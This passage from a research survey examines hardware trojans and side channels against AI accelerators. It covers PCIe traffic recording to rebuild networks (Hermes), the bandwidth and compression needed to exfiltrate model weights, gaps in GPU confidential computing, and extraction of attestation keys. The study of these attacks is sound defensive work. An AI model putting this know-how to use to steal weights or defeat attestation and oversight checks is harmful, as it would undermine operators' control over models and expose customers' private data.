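The middle step is the least certain, partly because GPUs protect memory differently. On a CPU running Linux, a program that gains the operating system's privileges can generally reach all of the machine's memory, so one bit is enough. On a GPU, another customer's model normally isn't in a program's page table, so switching off permission checks would not give the program access to it. A trojan would have to interfere with how the GPU translates addresses, or help the program change its page table.

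That is probably still feasible, because a chip designer knows the page table format and a trojan, unlike Rowhammer, would not depend on finding weak memory cells.

GPUs also contain small processors that run firmware. Nvidia's GPUs since the Turing generation of 2018 have one called the GPU System Processor, which takes over part of the driver's work. It resembles the processors in the CPU experiments more closely than the GPU's main cores do, and controlling it would presumably be very useful to an attacker. But outsiders can't simply load a program onto it, because the GPU accepts only firmware that Nvidia has digitally signed. The attacker would need a stolen signing key, help from inside the company, a flaw in the signed firmware, or a trojan that defeated the signature check.

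Signatures don't restrict the kernels that customers run on the main cores, so a customer who rents a GPU can run an attack program without breaking in. How much this helps an attacker depends on who else uses the hardware. A customer with a whole GPU can reach only their own model on it, unless the attack spreads to the host or leaves something behind for the next customer. When a company serves its own chatbot, outsiders send prompts but don't supply kernels, so an attacker would have to compromise an employee or a software library that the company installs.

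King and colleagues' shadow-mode attack got around this requirement by delivering its code in a network packet, which the operating system inspected and threw away, so they needed no account on the machine. A GPU behind a chatbot receives a user's message only after other software has turned it into a list of token numbers. The sender therefore has much less control over the bits that reach the GPU than over those in a network packet, which reaches the host's CPU intact.

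The CPU experiments therefore apply most directly to the CPU in the same server as the GPU. A trojan in that CPU could give an attacker's program control of the operating system and the GPU driver. The program could then change weights the same way as on any other compromised host, with no malicious circuit in the GPU. It could also look up where each weight is stored, much as the hidden code in the password attack looked up functions by name. A program with access only to the GPU's memory might instead find billions of unlabelled numbers.

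Confidential computing might not prevent this, because it relies on the CPU's circuits to keep the host's software away from a customer's data. A trojan in those circuits could disable the protection, although none of these experiments tested that. Even if an operator could verify every GPU in a datacenter, they would still have to trust the CPUs.

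## The Hermes attack: copying data first and interpreting it later

An attacker can steal a model by copying its numbers and working out later, on other machines, what they mean. To change the model's answer, the attacker would have to understand the numbers before altering them. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) rebuilt complete neural networks from a recording of the traffic between a computer and its GPU. They didn't use a trojan, but a trojan at the GPU's connection to the host would have access to much the same data.

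The Hermes researchers considered companies that sell a private model already installed on a machine at the customer's site. The vendor can encrypt the disk and protect the host's software, but the model still has to reach the GPU over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a processor and the cards in a computer. Ordinary GPUs could not encrypt that traffic. The researchers connected a protocol analyzer, a commercial device that records PCIe signals, and had each network classify a single picture.

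They tested three consumer cards, the GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti. The ranges in the table cover all three.

| Network | Parameters | Original accuracy | Rebuilt accuracy | Packets recorded | Minutes to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier | 544,522 | 98.25% | 98.25% | 1.1–3.0 million | 5–11 |
| VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 93.59% | 2.6–4.3 million | 11–17 |
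| ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 91.45% | 1.0–2.7 million | 6–10 |

The rebuilt networks matched the originals in weights and layer settings as well as in accuracy, which two different networks can share. They lacked only the dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training and do nothing afterwards.

### The work behind the minutes

The times in the table leave out most of the effort. Nvidia doesn't publish the format of the commands a computer sends to its GPUs, so the researchers sent known data back and forth, launched known kernels and searched the recordings for the resulting patterns. They then ran networks of known structure alongside Nvidia's profiling tool, which lists kernels as they run, to learn which kernel code belonged to which type of layer and where each launch command stored the layer's settings.

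Zhu and colleagues call this stage bridging the semantic gap between packets and the network. Part of the resulting database was specific to each card. In the command data, a convolution's stride, the distance its filter moves at each step, was in words 126 and 127 on the GT 730, 123 and 124 on the GTX 1080 Ti, and 120 and 121 on the RTX 2080 Ti.

The recorded packets arrived out of order, and only 1% to 2% of them were useful. The GPU often copied weights to a second address before using them, and later transfers could overwrite the first address. The researchers therefore started from each kernel launch and traced its data back to the original transfer.

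For the largest blocks of weights, the transfer command didn't include the length, so the researchers calculated it from the layer's dimensions. A convolution with 3-by-3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels, for example, has 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights. But the dimensions come from the kernel launch, which happens after the transfer, so a circuit that had to recognise the weights as they arrived would need information the computer had not yet sent.

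### Why a thief can wait

Suppose a thief has copied the traffic-sign layer's stored weights, 1, 1, 2, 3, −1 and 0, but doesn't know whether the software stored them by rows or by columns. The thief also has a photograph of a stop sign that produces the activations 2, 1 and 3. Reading the weights by rows gives 9 for "stop" and 5 for "right of way". Reading them by columns gives 1 for "stop" and 5 for "right of way", which is the wrong answer, so the thief keeps the first reading. With a real model, the thief could test many layouts and number formats this way, and a wrong guess would do no harm and alert nobody.

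A targeted trojan allows no such experimentation, because it has to identify its target data as the chip processes it. For instance, the memory trojan of Zhao and colleagues had to find the end of a network while it was still running.

Copying also removes most of the timing problem. The designer of a leak doesn't need to know which model the chip will run, and a copy already taken stays readable if the owner later changes the data layout or retrains the model. The thief can buy the same type of GPU afterwards, install the same software and build the database then. The stolen model still loses value over time, since its owner will eventually release a better one.

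How much an attacker can reconstruct depends on where the data is copied. The PCIe recordings contained weights along with the commands and addresses that the researchers needed for their method of matching weights to layers. A trojan beside a multiplier might copy numbers from many layers without recording where each belonged, and extra computing power can't always recover that missing information.

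The published test was also small. Each computer had one GPU, and the largest network had 15 million parameters. The analyzer had 8 gigabytes of memory, half for each direction of traffic. A version of VGG-16 with about 500 megabytes of weights didn't quite fit, because the surrounding commands and packet data took up so much space. Zhu and colleagues point to analyzers with 64 gigabytes and suggest recording a large network in several parts, but they didn't test either. In a datacenter, an attacker would need to record the connections of every GPU that held part of the model, and to do so while the software was loading the weights.

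### Getting a trillion weights out of the building

The attacker in the Hermes scenario holds the recording device, but a trojan in a datacenter has to send its copy somewhere, which is difficult for large models. A trillion weights of one byte each are 8 trillion bits. At 1 kilobit per second, sending them takes 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10³ = 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 254 years.

| Rate | A trillion one-byte weights | A 256-bit key |
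|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit per second | 254 years | A quarter of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | A quarter of a millisecond |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | A quarter of a microsecond |

The slowest rate might suit a signal hidden in a chip's power use or timing. The fastest would require a good, unmonitored network connection. Inside the server, speed is hardly a constraint. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports about 10 gigabytes per second between a computer and one B200 GPU, even with encryption on. At that speed, a trillion bytes would take 100 seconds.

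A trojan wouldn't need to store the model while sending it, because the weights stay in the GPU's memory. But a B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the operator would have to spread this model over at least six B200s. A trojan in one GPU could directly copy only that GPU's share. The operator might also load a new version during a 93-day transfer, leaving the thief with parts of two models.

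Thieves can reduce these times by compressing the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who already controls a model's server and hides the stolen data in the model's answers to fake accounts. The compression method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with a reference to a similar one in a shared table. This damages the model, but the thief can repair it with further training after the theft.

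They compressed the language model Qwen2-1.5B to 1.15 bits per weight. After repair with a billion tokens of training, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was only 1.6% lower than the original's. The same training applied to random weights produced a model that did no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed copy. (The paper calls this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.)

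The saving is smaller in the example above, where each weight starts with 8 bits instead of 16. Compressing to 1.15 bits per weight cuts the 93 days to 13 and the 254 years to 36. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may compress to 0.1 bits per weight, which would shorten the times to 28 hours and about three years. They base this on how closely the compressed weights of Llama-3-70B matched the originals, rather than on a test of the repaired model's answers.

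Speed matters partly because a longer theft is easier to catch. If defenders have a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, a T-day transfer finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a 93-day transfer would succeed about 39% of the time and a 13-day transfer about 88% of the time.

These results apply more to malicious software than to trojans. The compression method builds its tables by repeatedly comparing groups of weights, which a compromised server can do easily but a small hidden circuit can't. Leaking a whole model through a trojan is therefore easy only in that the designer doesn't need to understand the model. The attacker still needs either a fast channel for sending the data out or a great deal of time.

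### Which 256 bits?

A small secret can be sent quickly over a slow channel: at 1 kilobit per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a second. But a good key looks like random data, and 183 gigabytes of memory can hold about 5.7 billion blocks of that size. If the trojan can't identify the key, it has to send every block, which would take about 46 years at the same rate.

A trojan that copies only a small secret therefore faces the semantic gap again, because it has to recognise a key, a password or one customer's message while the chip is running, much as a targeted payload has to recognise a particular weight. Software can help, as in *GPUBreach*, where researchers used page tables to control memory and copy keys from an Nvidia library. Without such help, an attacker has to either copy a lot of data or know a lot about what to look for.

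Secrets that the hardware itself uses are an exception, because the chip's design defines their role, just as it defines the format of a page table. An H100, for example, has an identity key that Nvidia burns into it during manufacture and that only one security processor can read.

One such key can be more useful than a large amount of copied data. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted a key that Intel processors use to prove that a protected virtual machine is genuine. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The traffic was encrypted, but identical data produced identical encrypted data, so the researchers could compare the recordings with a dictionary of known patterns.

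With this key, they ran GPU programs without any protection while passing Nvidia's confidential computing checks. A customer who trusted those checks would send private data to the unprotected machine, so the attacker wouldn't need a slow hidden channel to get it. The attack didn't involve a trojan, but it required physical access to the server and control of its operating system. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix for the company's affected processors because AMD's security guarantees don't cover physical attacks.

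### How GPU encryption has changed the exposure

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines how it works on the H100. The GPU and the driver in the customer's protected virtual machine agree on a master secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The virtual machine encrypts data and leaves it in a buffer that the host can read. A part of the GPU called a copy engine then fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected region of GPU memory.

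An analyzer on the PCIe connection would therefore record encrypted weights. Gu and colleagues conclude that the feature makes attacks like Hermes harder, but they also found gaps, none of which exposed a model's weights. The contents of messages between the driver and the GPU's system processor are encrypted, but most of their metadata is still readable. The duration of some transfers can reveal their size, and the host can tamper with some of the signals that coordinate work.

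The researchers couldn't inspect the path that matters most for models, because Nvidia keeps the relevant parts of its CUDA software closed. They could only infer that this software encrypts weights and kernels. Asad and Grunseid provide some support for this. When they copied 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to its host, the host's encryption library decrypted 8.44 gibibytes. However, they were studying performance and assumed the system was secure.

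Protection also depends on the GPU's generation. The H100 leaves data unencrypted in its own memory and on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the newer B100 encrypts both. The B200 that Asad and Grunseid tested, from the same Blackwell generation, encrypted NVLink traffic.

| Where the data is | Hermes test GPUs | H100, protection on | Blackwell, protection on |
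|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the host | Readable | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Connection between GPUs | Not tested | Readable | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Readable | Readable | Encrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* |
| Multipliers | Readable | Readable | Readable |

Operators have to switch the protection on, and the slowdown it causes has been one reason not to. On the B200, Asad and Grunseid found that it slowed a well-configured language model service by about 1% to 3%, a poorly configured one by 30% to 40%, and training on eight GPUs by 10% to 13%.

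The last row of the table stays the same because the multipliers need the unencrypted weights. If encryption turned the "stop" weights 1, 1 and 2 into 173, 9 and 88, multiplying those by the activations would give a meaningless score, so the GPU has to decrypt the weights first. A trojan in a network card or elsewhere on the route to the GPU would copy only encrypted data, but one inside the GPU, past the point of decryption, could still copy the decrypted weights.

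The GPU's rules make it harder to get that copy out. Once the computing units have used protected memory, the hardware blocks them from using any other memory, and the copy engine encrypts whatever leaves protected memory. But circuits enforce these rules, and a malicious designer might be able to change those circuits.

The usual check on a GPU's authenticity would not reveal such a change either. Before sending any data, the customer's software requests a signed report from the GPU. The report contains digital fingerprints of the GPU's firmware and settings, and proves that the chip has a genuine Nvidia identity. A GPU that left the factory with an extra circuit could have a genuine identity and the same firmware and settings as a clean one, so its report would be valid.

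## Why published demonstrations rarely use datacenter GPUs

Researchers have recorded GPUs' traffic, disturbed their memory and exploited their rounding errors, but none of the GPUs in those experiments had been altered during manufacturing. The published hardware trojans against neural networks are in other kinds of chip. This may be because GPU trojans are hard to make, or because few researchers are in a position to make one.

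### Nine trojans, none of them in a GPU

Three more published attacks suggest what researchers usually target instead of datacenter GPUs. *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan, 2019) describes attacks on FPGA designs that each ran one image classifier. The attacker knows the network's weights, has 100 sample pictures, and uses both to find values that one layer rarely produces. When such a value appears, the trojan replaces the next picture with a stored one. It did so for 20 of 1,000 test pictures.

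In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, Chen, Huang and colleagues put generic trojans into the source code of a circuit that reads handwritten digits. One trojan fed the multipliers the wrong data instead of the weights, which lowered accuracy from 99.64% to 6.32%. Another leaked the weights without changing accuracy.

In *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices*, Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues simulated a trojan in an analog accelerator, which stores weights as the conductance of memory cells instead of as bits. The trojan leaked more than 90% of a digit classifier's weights through the chip's power use.

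The table adds six trojans from earlier sections.

| Trojan | Platform | Model | Payload | Built or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao, 2018 | Chip for one network | MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers | Chosen answer for one picture | Simulated |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | Memory controller of a reusable accelerator | ImageNet classifiers | Lower accuracy | Simulated |
| Odetola and colleagues, 2019 | FPGA design for one network | MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers | Wrong answers | Simulated |
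| Chen and colleagues, 2019 or later | Circuit for one network | MNIST classifier | Lower accuracy or leaked weights | Simulated |
| Hu and colleagues, 2020 | Memory controller of a reusable accelerator | ImageNet classifiers | Chosen answer for every picture | Simulated |
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | Analog accelerator | Digit classifier | Leaked weights | Simulated |
| Warnecke and colleagues, 2024 | Xilinx DPU, a reusable accelerator | Traffic-sign classifier | "Stop" read as "right of way" | Ran on an FPGA board |
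| Amgain and colleagues, 2025 | Chips for one network each | Image classifiers | Chosen answer for pictures with a patch | Circuits evaluated in design software |
| Ahmed and colleagues, 2026 | FINN accelerators for one network each | MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers | One class forced, suppressed or swapped | Ran on an FPGA board |

These papers come from web searches and the reference lists of *FINN-Tro* and the 2021 survey by Xu and colleagues. They are not a complete or random sample, so the proportions in the table are weak evidence about the whole field.

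Several related attacks are not in the table. Ahmed and colleagues cite recent trojans in accelerators for transformers and for spiking networks, which imitate the pulses of nerve cells. Both trojans severely reduced accuracy with very little extra circuitry. They also cite ShrinkBox (2025), which alters the boxes that an object detector draws so that a driver-assistance system misjudges distances. Judging by its title, ShrinkBox is a backdoor in the model, not a trojan in a chip. Logic locking protects a chip by making it compute wrongly unless it receives a secret key. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, by Xu, Liu and colleagues, turns this technique into an attack.

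The networks in the table, like the chips, are small. Six of the nine papers used handwritten digits or the small photographs of CIFAR-10 for at least some of their tests, and none used a language model. Xu and colleagues complained in 2021 that most hardware attacks used such small datasets, and *FINN-Tro* still used both in 2026. A GPU's circuitry doesn't prevent researchers from attacking a larger network on an FPGA, so convenience probably explains some of these choices.

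### The reasons researchers give

The reason researchers give most openly for not using datacenter GPUs is that they are interested in small devices. HAMLOCK excludes commercial GPUs for this reason. Odetola and colleagues explain that companies have moved networks from the cloud to embedded accelerators because of concerns about privacy and delay, and that these companies hire outside firms to design the hardware faster. Those firms receive the network as part of the job, whereas a company that buys GPUs doesn't need to show Nvidia its model. Work on small devices therefore assumes a supply chain that gives the attacker both the model and access to the chip, which makes a targeted payload much easier to design.

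But researchers do study datacenter GPUs. They have tested A100s and H100s for rounding differences and tried Rowhammer on an A100, which anyone can do on a GPU they have bought or rented. Inserting a trojan, however, requires changing the circuit, and Nvidia doesn't give its customers the design. Xilinx supplies the DPU as a design that customers load onto an FPGA, and FINN's compiler is open source, so the two trojans in the table that ran on hardware started from designs that researchers could get.

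Wu and colleagues say that closed designs limited their work. No commercial analog accelerator was openly available, so they simulated a generic one based on published research. They also restricted the attack to accelerators that allow little choice in the number and size of layers, and left more complex models for future work. That restriction is some evidence that flexible hardware is harder to attack. However, their trojan leaks weights, so the restriction doesn't show how much flexibility would hinder a payload that changes a model's behaviour.

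Warnecke and colleagues state most clearly that the semantic gap affects attackers. They made their trojan programmable because companies design chips such as Google's TPU and Apple's Neural Engine independently of the models the chips will later run. However, they don't give the semantic gap as a reason for choosing an FPGA.

### Boards, simulators and manufactured chips

An FPGA lets researchers test a trojan on hardware without paying a factory, and they can load a corrected version when something fails, but the design has to fit on the board. In *FINN-Tro*, the trojan-free 12-layer CIFAR-10 accelerator used 48% of the lookup tables and 71% of the block memory on the PYNQ-Z1. A design the size of a datacenter GPU would be far too large for that board.

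Simulation avoids this limit but can be extremely slow. Tung and colleagues needed more than three million simulator hours for their two-core GPU. Much of that time went to repeating short programs with different faults, so simulating a single trojan would take far less. But showing a trojan altering a language model's answers would require simulating a much longer computation, or modeling most of the GPU in less detail.

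Universities cannot afford to manufacture a modern GPU. That cost would explain why nobody has made a trojaned GPU, but not why nobody has simulated one, and none of these researchers gives it as a reason for their choice of chip. University researchers have manufactured smaller chips containing trojans, including the processor with the A2 trojan.

The shortage extends well beyond GPUs. Moschos and Keromytis (2022) write in *The Design and Implementation of an Open-Source Hardware Trojan* that trojans in modern, realistic and complex designs of any kind are scarce. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) note in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* that industrial chips often have hundreds of thousands to millions of internal connections, while the public examples researchers use to test trojan detectors are far smaller.

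They also attribute gaps in the literature to the ethical and operational risks of publishing a working malicious design. Their own tool produces patterns that resemble trojans but leave the chip's behaviour unchanged. Moschos and Keromytis were less cautious and released theirs as open source. But a group that had built a trojan for a widely used GPU would have much more reason to keep the details private.

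### The missing generic trojans

The same searches found no published generic trojan in a GPU either. The semantic gap hinders only targeted trojans, so it can't be the main reason for the lack of GPU trojans. Something must hinder both kinds, and the best candidates are closed designs and the size of the hardware.

The semantic gap isn't needed to explain why there are so few published demonstrations on datacenter GPUs, so their scarcity is poor evidence for the gap, though it doesn't count against it either. Better evidence comes from how GPUs store and process weights, and from what attackers had to know in the cases where they succeeded.

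The two explanations also overlap. In *Vortex*, Tine, Elsabbagh and colleagues partly attribute the shortage of open GPU designs to the complexity of GPU instruction sets and software. Complex software also keeps changing where a weight is stored and which kernel uses it. The complexity that makes GPUs hard to study may therefore also make targeted trojans hard to build, and counting papers can't separate the two effects.

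Ordinary processors are a useful comparison because researchers have had open designs to work with for many years. They have put trojans into the Leon3, the OR1200 and, in the work of Moschos and Keromytis, a 64-bit RISC-V processor. The RISC-V trojan attacks the protection that stops an ordinary program from overwriting the operating system's memory. The processor's specification already defined what that protection does.

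### Open GPU designs

A researcher without Nvidia's files could still try an open GPU design. FGPU is a GPU-like processor for FPGAs. In *Security-Aware Physical Synthesis of Integrated Circuits*, Perez (2023) adapted it into G-GPU, a version for manufactured chips. Vortex extends the open RISC-V instruction set to GPUs. Vertical Research Group's *MIAOW GPU* describes a compute unit, the part of a GPU that does the calculations, based on an instruction set AMD has published.

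A few web searches found no trojans in FGPU, Vortex or MIAOW. Perez considered trojans in G-GPU only as something to defend against. For instance, two compute units could do the same work, and a difference between their results might reveal a trojan in one of them. Perez also says the lack of open GPU designs for manufactured chips has arguably contributed to a lack of research on protecting GPUs from side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as power use.

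Perez built trojans in silicon that leak information through the chip's power use. The same thesis includes the open GPU, but Perez put the trojans in four cryptographic cores. A cryptographic core is a natural target because an encryption key is small and valuable, and the circuit's design determines where the key is. Such cores are also the traditional test case in hardware security, so Perez may have chosen them as much out of habit as because a GPU is harder to target.

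The lack of attacks on open GPUs is some evidence that closed designs aren't the whole explanation. That evidence is limited because few people work on open GPUs, and fewer still also work on trojans and neural networks. The open designs are also far from datacenter hardware. The largest version of G-GPU that Perez produced has 8 compute units, while an A100 has 108 equivalent cores. Sarda, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Control Flow and Data Access in RISC-V GPGPUs*, describe Vortex as a young platform that can't yet compete with commercial GPUs on performance.

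A successful attack on Vortex would also be easy to misread. A researcher who wrote the only program running on it, chose the data layout and then designed a trojan to match would have closed the semantic gap in advance. The attack would not show whether the trojan still worked when the GPU ran a different program.

A fairer test would finalize the trojan before the model is chosen. One group could put a targeted and a generic payload into an open GPU, then hand the finished design to a second group, which would choose the model, precision and kernels. In the traffic-sign layer, a payload that zeroed the third stored number would succeed or fail depending on the second group's data layout, while one that halted the chip would work with any layout. If the generic payload kept working on real models while the targeted one failed, the semantic gap would be the likely cause, because both payloads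 had the same hardware and designers.

Programmable chips might also be harder to defend. Chen and colleagues detected all their trojans with formal verification, a method that checks every possible behaviour of a design against stated rules. Detection took 0.3 seconds on average, after a week of random simulation had activated none of the trojans. One rule was that weights may not leave the circuit without passing through the convolution unit. A GPU has no such rule, because programs routinely copy weights from one place to another. This gives researchers another reason to prefer fixed circuits, where they can demonstrate both an attack and a defence.

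### A claim about GPU trojans and its source

Some surveys give the impression that GPU demonstrations already exist. Smith and Ingram state that trojans in GPUs or TPUs can insert backdoors, but the only work they cite for this is the survey by Xu and colleagues. That survey lists backdoor insertion as one of six goals that an attacker might have. The list covers hardware attacks in general, including those that use faults or side channels, and isn't specific to any type of chip.

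The survey's discussion of trojans cites ten works, including the attacks by Clements and Lao, Zhao and colleagues, Odetola and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues. None of the ten titles mentions a GPU or TPU. The survey also cites experiments on real GPUs, but these were side-channel attacks that revealed a network's structure but not its weights. The claim about backdoors is therefore a reasonable statement of what might be possible, but the survey contains no demonstration of it.

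Smith and Ingram's other GPU examples in the same passage, such as the Hermes attack, concern real hardware, but they involve stealing models or observing them from outside, without a trojan. A reader of the whole passage could easily conclude that researchers had inserted backdoors through GPU circuitry.

### How much a missing paper reveals

The absence of a paper is informative only if enough people could have written it. Suppose that a group able to alter a GPU design would have a 30% chance of building and publishing a targeted trojan if such trojans were easy, and a 3% chance if they were hard. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the groups as independent. With three groups, the chance of seeing no paper is

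- 0.7³ ≈ 34% if the trojans are easy
- 0.97³ ≈ 91% if they are hard.

With only a few groups, seeing no paper would be about 2.7 times as likely if the trojans were hard as if they were easy, which is weak evidence of difficulty. With 30 groups, the chance of seeing no paper would be about 40% if the trojans were hard and 0.002% if they were easy, so the absence would be close to conclusive. Nobody knows the real number of groups, but closed designs keep it small.

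Some people outside universities have access to the RTL of datacenter GPUs. Tyagi and colleagues used the RTL of Nvidia's H100 to simulate accidental faults, and someone with the same files could presumably simulate a trojan. A GPU company that did so would have commercial reasons not to publish the result.

A state's intelligence agency might have stolen a GPU design or recruited an engineer who worked on it, but it would have every reason to keep a working trojan secret. Its chance of publishing would be near zero whether the trojan was easy or hard to build, so the lack of publications from agencies isn't evidence either way. Warnecke and colleagues note that one party could alter the hardware and another prepare the backdoor, without either knowing the details of the other's work. An agency could divide the job this way among people in different companies.

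Public reports of real incidents don't settle the matter either. Amgain and colleagues cite documented backdoors in military-grade FPGAs and in modules that check a computer's software as it starts, but acknowledge that incidents involving AI accelerators have not been widely observed. Perez mentions a heavily debated allegation that Chinese spies added a component to server motherboards, affecting almost 30 US companies. Amazon and Apple, two of the companies named, denied it. Even if true, the allegation concerns a part added to a circuit board, not a change inside a GPU.

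A well-funded agency working in secret would avoid most of the obstacles that academic researchers face. It could test its trojan on the full design, with the software that customers use, and try again on the next generation if it failed. It would still face the timing problem, but if the trojan misfired in a datacenter, engineers would probably treat the GPU as faulty and replace it. They want to get the work running again, and few operators would pay to have a failed chip taken apart to look for an extra circuit.
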